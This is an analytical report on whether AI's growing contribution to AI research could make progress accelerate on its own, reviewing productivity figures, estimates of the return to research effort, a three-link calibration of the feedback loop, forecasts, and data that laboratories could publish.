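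Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers on arXiv had grown fastest in artificial intelligence. But papers in general didn't seem to contain more results, measured by their figures, tables and theorems. Authors had published more papers each since late 2022, mostly because papers had more coauthors.

### How much is left at the end

The next table lists the main figures, where 1 means no change. The dates and groups differ, so only the broad pattern is informative.

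| Measure | Group | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic, spring 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Working time of people and agents together, compared with people alone | OpenAI, August 2026 | 4.1 |
| Output, by researchers' own estimate | Anthropic, March 2026 | about 4 |
| Speed, by workers' own estimate | METR's survey, early 2026 | 3 |
| Value of work, by workers' own estimate | METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4–2 |
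| Growth of scores on Anthropic's capabilities index | Anthropic, since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| AI's share of that speed-up | METR's guess | about 1.6 |

The last figure is 1.9 divided by 1.2, the multiple that METR's guess implies for Anthropic without AI's help.

An eightfold rise in code can easily produce only a twofold rise in progress. If AI makes 60 per cent of a project eight times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project runs 2.1 times as fast. The remaining 40 per cent could include waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to try. Some of the extra code is also of little value, and some of the ideas it tests will fail.

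METR's estimate for the company as a whole is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's own view was similar, but it was more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

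Even a 1.6-fold speedup would be large, because a year's worth of progress would take seven and a half months. Most of the change has come since late 2025.

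## Estimates of how strong the loop is

AI's contribution could raise the pace of progress once, or it could make progress keep accelerating. The outcome depends largely on r, the return to research effort. Software alone can keep progress accelerating only if r is above 1. Researchers have estimated r from the history of older software. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the whole loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research.

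### Measuring r in older software

The best data come from the records of Stockfish, a chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used these records in *Estimating Idea Production*. Doubling the program's computing time raises its rating by about 99 points, so they counted every 99 points gained from better code as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

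They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The data therefore favour a loop that slows down, but don't rule out one that accelerates. Their fitted values of λ and β, 0.39 and 0.48, give a growth exponent of 0.92, so if AI took over all the work on such a program, each doubling of efficiency would take only 6 per cent longer than the one before.

Other kinds of software have no such records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues' only measure of progress was the average time that efficiency took to double, and they measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. They first assumed that r was probably between 0.03 and 37.5, a deliberately wide range, and then used the doubling time to narrow it.

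| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (training compute) | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (number of attempts needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

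All four estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to the chess estimate, which has the best data, and concludes that the evidence for a software-only explosion isn't strong. Computer vision has poorer data but is much more like today's AI research, since both involve training neural networks. So r could plausibly be above or below 1.

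Later work depends heavily on these few numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 by default and cites Erdil and colleagues for it. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same research. The values of r in these models are similar, near 1, mostly because they come from one set of estimates.

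### From computer vision to automated AI research

Eth and Davidson adjusted the historical figures to get their range of about 0.5 to 2 for AI research on fixed hardware. To reach the median of 1.2 that he and Houlden used, Davidson started with computer vision and made five changes.

| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
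| Methods used after pretraining improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for methods that suit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish more steeply as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Davidson doubled r in the first step because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Without that doubling, r would fall to about 0.85 even before the last adjustment. He allowed for a threefold error in either direction, which gives the simulation's range of 0.4 to 3.6.

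Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, tried a more direct method, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of published authors. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so combined research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r of about 0.96.

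That figure applies to a laboratory whose staff and compute are both growing. In a software-only loop, compute stays fixed and only the thinking, which has a weight of one third, grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore divided r by three, which gives about 0.3. The same correction lowers the computer vision estimate from 1.44 to 0.48.

Davidson made a much smaller correction for the same problem. He lowered r from 4 to 3 when compute for experiments stopped growing, partly because growing compute hadn't let laboratories run more experiments at the size of the largest models. If he had divided r by three at that step, his estimate would have been 0.75 instead of 1.7 before the last step. Much of the disagreement about r is therefore about how much researchers can achieve without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu found opposite answers to that question in data from the same four companies.

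### Why the history can't settle it

Estimating r requires measuring how much research went into a technology, and it's hard to decide whose work to count. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let signals skip layers of a network and came largely from research on computer vision. Counting only language researchers, or only OpenAI's staff, leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the laboratories. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of r.

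Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly either. Researchers usually infer it from the part of AI's improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so any error in the estimated effect of compute causes an error in the estimate of r.

The most serious difficulty is that staff and compute grew together. If both triple every year while efficiency also triples, the data are equally consistent with researchers producing all the progress and with experiments run on the added compute producing all of it. Adding a million AI researchers but no chips would speed up progress much more in the first case than in the second.

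When effort and output rise together, it is also hard to tell whether effort caused progress at all. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, where research effort and productivity had both trended upwards since 1948. Productivity fell for some years after 1976, but the two were still so closely correlated that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for measuring λ and β separately. A standard test couldn't reject the possibility that research effort had no effect on productivity growth (p = 0.13). This weakens the low estimate of r that Bloom and colleagues' data seemed to support, though it would be strange to conclude that research achieves nothing. The same test did reject the possibility of no effect in the chess data (p = 0.004), because effort and efficiency were much less closely correlated there.

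Even there, cause and effect could run the other way. Developers may do more work when a field looks promising, which would make effort seem more productive than it is.

Many estimates, including Ho and Whitfill's laboratory figure, are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This ratio is exact only if both have been growing steadily for long enough to reach a steady state. For Stockfish, dividing 55 per cent by 23 per cent gives 2.4, almost three times the result of the fuller analysis. In the fitted model, effort growing by 23 per cent a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year, so the 55 per cent growth couldn't have lasted.

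### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that AI does all the research. They break the loop into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. "Research effort" here combines people's work, experiments and the work of AI agents. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

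The return to research is r, with compute for experiments now counted as part of the effort. The 6.5 is the slope of the ECI against the natural logarithm of training compute. The middle term is the least certain, because estimating it requires knowing how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point.

The return to research is estimated as growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort. Efficiency had roughly tripled each year, and so had staff and compute, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The gain per ECI point must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

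To see why 15 per cent is the threshold, suppose algorithms become 10 per cent more efficient, which raises the ECI by about 0.62 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort rises by about 10 per cent, which is enough to produce another 10 per cent improvement in algorithms, and so on. If each point raises effort by only 9 per cent, effort rises by 5.5 per cent. The next improvement is then 5.5 per cent, the one after that is about 3 per cent, and the effect dies out.

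Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since coding agents arrived, each one-point rise in a model's score has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity wasn't clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. The match between the gain and the score is loose, because the researchers were describing their work with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

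With these numbers, the three terms multiply to 0.56, so the loop isn't strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. It would still amplify other gains. If extra staff or chips would eventually raise efficiency by 1 per cent without feedback, the loop would increase that gain to 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …, or about 2.3 per cent. A laboratory in this position could make much faster progress than it would without AI, but it would need growing inputs to keep up the pace.

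### How easily the verdict changes

In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The next table is a separate calculation, not from their paper, that applies their formula to other plausible values. It keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year and the slope at 6.5. The last two columns give the strength of the loop, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

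| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength if AI doubled productivity (4% per point) | Strength if AI quadrupled it (9% per point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list include Ho's guess of tenfold growth in efficiency. Using it instead of threefold growth lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which makes the loop strong enough if the fourfold productivity gain is real. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the loop is too weak in every row of the table.

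The combination of estimates that reverses the conclusion must also fit the observed rise in capability. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, a slope of 6.5 would imply a rise of about 25 ECI points a year, compared with the observed 14. Lowering the slope to 4 reduces the predicted rise to 15 points but also reduces the loop's strength to 0.73. The slope of 6.5 fits only if training compute has hardly grown since 2024, because efficiency alone would then account for 15 points a year. That is possible if Ho is right about the recent slowdown in training compute.

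The estimate of growth in effort may also be out of date. Ho's tenfold figure is from 2026, while the threefold growth in effort comes mostly from earlier years, before AI agents used much compute. Suppose that running agents takes 5 per cent of research spending and that their use grew 100-fold in a year, as OpenAI's figures make plausible. Total effort would then have grown about 3.6-fold, and the cell with a strength of 1.18 would fall to 1.02, almost at the threshold.

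Three assumptions in the calibration deserve particular doubt.

- **Past growth was steady.** The return to research comes from dividing two growth rates, the method that overstated r for chess by a factor of almost three. An equally large error here would raise the threshold from 15 to about 45 per cent.
- **Better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability.** The slope of 6.5 describes what happens when training compute grows. If many methods work well only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms on a fixed amount of compute will raise the ECI by less.
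- **Researchers know how much AI helps them.** Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It may also apply only to people's own work. By an estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI quadrupled the output of that third and left the rest unchanged, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is only 3 per cent per ECI point, which is too little in every row of the table.

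Other simplifications may make the loop look weaker than it is. Nine per cent is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably risen over that range. For example, if productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the gain over the last five would be 14 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

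The calibration also leaves out loops that are slower or less well understood. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. It can also find ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second effect adds to the main loop's strength and could push it past 1. They think the effect is weak now, because agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained little from spending beyond the first few thousand dollars.

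The choice of capability scale does not affect the estimated strength of the loop. If the index used points half as large, the slope would double and the gain per point would halve, so their product would stay the same.

### A check based on spending

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle term, without asking researchers how productive they feel. It treats a better model as equivalent to a larger number of copies of the old one. From work on the trade-off between training and running models, they estimate that one ECI point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. The extra research this brings depends on how much AI researchers contribute in the first place. Companies that spend their money well will spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, so the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives an estimate:

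gain in research effort per ECI point = γ × AI's share of research spending

The estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. At a γ of 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 0.15, even the entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. If the threshold is 7 per cent, the laboratory would have to spend between a quarter and a half of its budget.

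No laboratory publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which supports their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. The values of γ are uncertain because they combine two studies of different tasks and model generations, and the work on the trade-off dates from 2023. Agents that can pursue an idea for days may benefit from extra capability in ways those studies couldn't measure.

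### Why a local measurement can't settle the long run

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that whether progress is heading for a singularity depends on how the equation behaves as A becomes arbitrarily large. So better data could show that the loop had passed the threshold without showing that progress was heading for one.

Measuring the elasticity at one level of A can't establish whether A will reach infinity at a finite date, as two of the earlier equations show. When dA/dt is proportional to A^1.1, the elasticity is 1.1 at every level, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. When dA/dt is proportional to A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1, so growth always accelerates, but A never reaches infinity. Where log A is 10, both elasticities are 1.1, so even a perfectly precise measurement there couldn't distinguish the two equations. A would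 have to grow 22,000-fold from that level for the second elasticity to fall to 1.05.

Economists usually assume a power of A, which rules out the second possibility. Ord writes that the conclusion then comes mostly from the assumed form of the equation. His mathematics also requires growth to remain possible at every level. If progress stopped at some level, a high elasticity below that level wouldn't get growth past it.

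A low estimate is not final either, because a loop with a strength of 0.56 could become self-sustaining if AI took over the tasks that now hold researchers back. *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends tracking each successive generation's gains together with the time and resources it takes and whether the gains carry over to other fields.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can draw on evidence that the formula leaves out, but the three best-known ones are about different events. Cunningham and colleagues report two of them, one from a panel that METR surveyed in 2025 and one from Jack Clark of Anthropic. The third comes from the simulation by Davidson and Houlden.

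| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's panel, experts | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| METR's panel, superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system exists that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | After AI can do all AI research, software alone brings more than three years of progress in under a year | about 60% |

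Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events. METR's panel considered a large acceleration. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, tripling its growth rate would make it grow 1,000-fold a year. But the acceleration wouldn't have to sustain itself to fit the panel's forecast, and a surge in chip spending could contribute to it.

Those probabilities may now be too low. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so this estimate suggests that effective compute has been growing almost twice as fast there, and three years remain until 2029. However, the estimate for all developers together is only 1.4.

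Clark forecasts automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume in their forecast that AI can already do all the research and that AI researchers will be numerous and fast from the start. Their starting point is therefore not quite the same as Clark's milestone. If it were, someone who accepted both forecasts would give a probability of about 36 per cent that AI reaches full automation by the end of 2028 and that software then brings more than three years of progress in under a year.

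### Figures that laboratories could publish

Outside researchers have to guess at most of the numbers in the calibration, but the laboratories know many of them. According to the July note for METR, laboratories had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months, including Anthropic's figures on code and productivity. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that are still missing.

| What laboratories could publish | What it would help to estimate | What is available now |
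|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including later stages of training | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training | Whether better algorithms work without more compute | Small academic experiments |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth in research effort | Total staff |
| Yearly spending on experiments, by research area | Growth in effort, and how far experiments limit it | Figures for single years at a few companies |
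| Yearly spending on running AI for research | Growth in effort, and the gain per ECI point | Almost nothing |
| Total research spending, with an index of its prices | A second measure of growth in effort | Partial figures for compute |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | AI's direct contribution to research | Benchmarks and contests |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | The same | Individual examples |

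They also ask for spending on data, which could explain part of what now counts as algorithmic progress. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, because a laboratory that disclosed how fast its algorithms were improving would show competitors how far ahead it was. Shares of spending would reveal less about its methods and would fill the largest gap in the formula.

A laboratory could measure the gain per ECI point directly by randomly assigning researchers to models of different ability and comparing how much they achieved. METR's November pilot came close to this. In it, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If the two models were about four ECI points apart, the gain would be 15 per cent per point, and if they were eight apart, about 7 per cent. But the pilot's task had a single score, which most research lacks.

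Laboratories could measure how far thinking can replace experiments by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they could make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.
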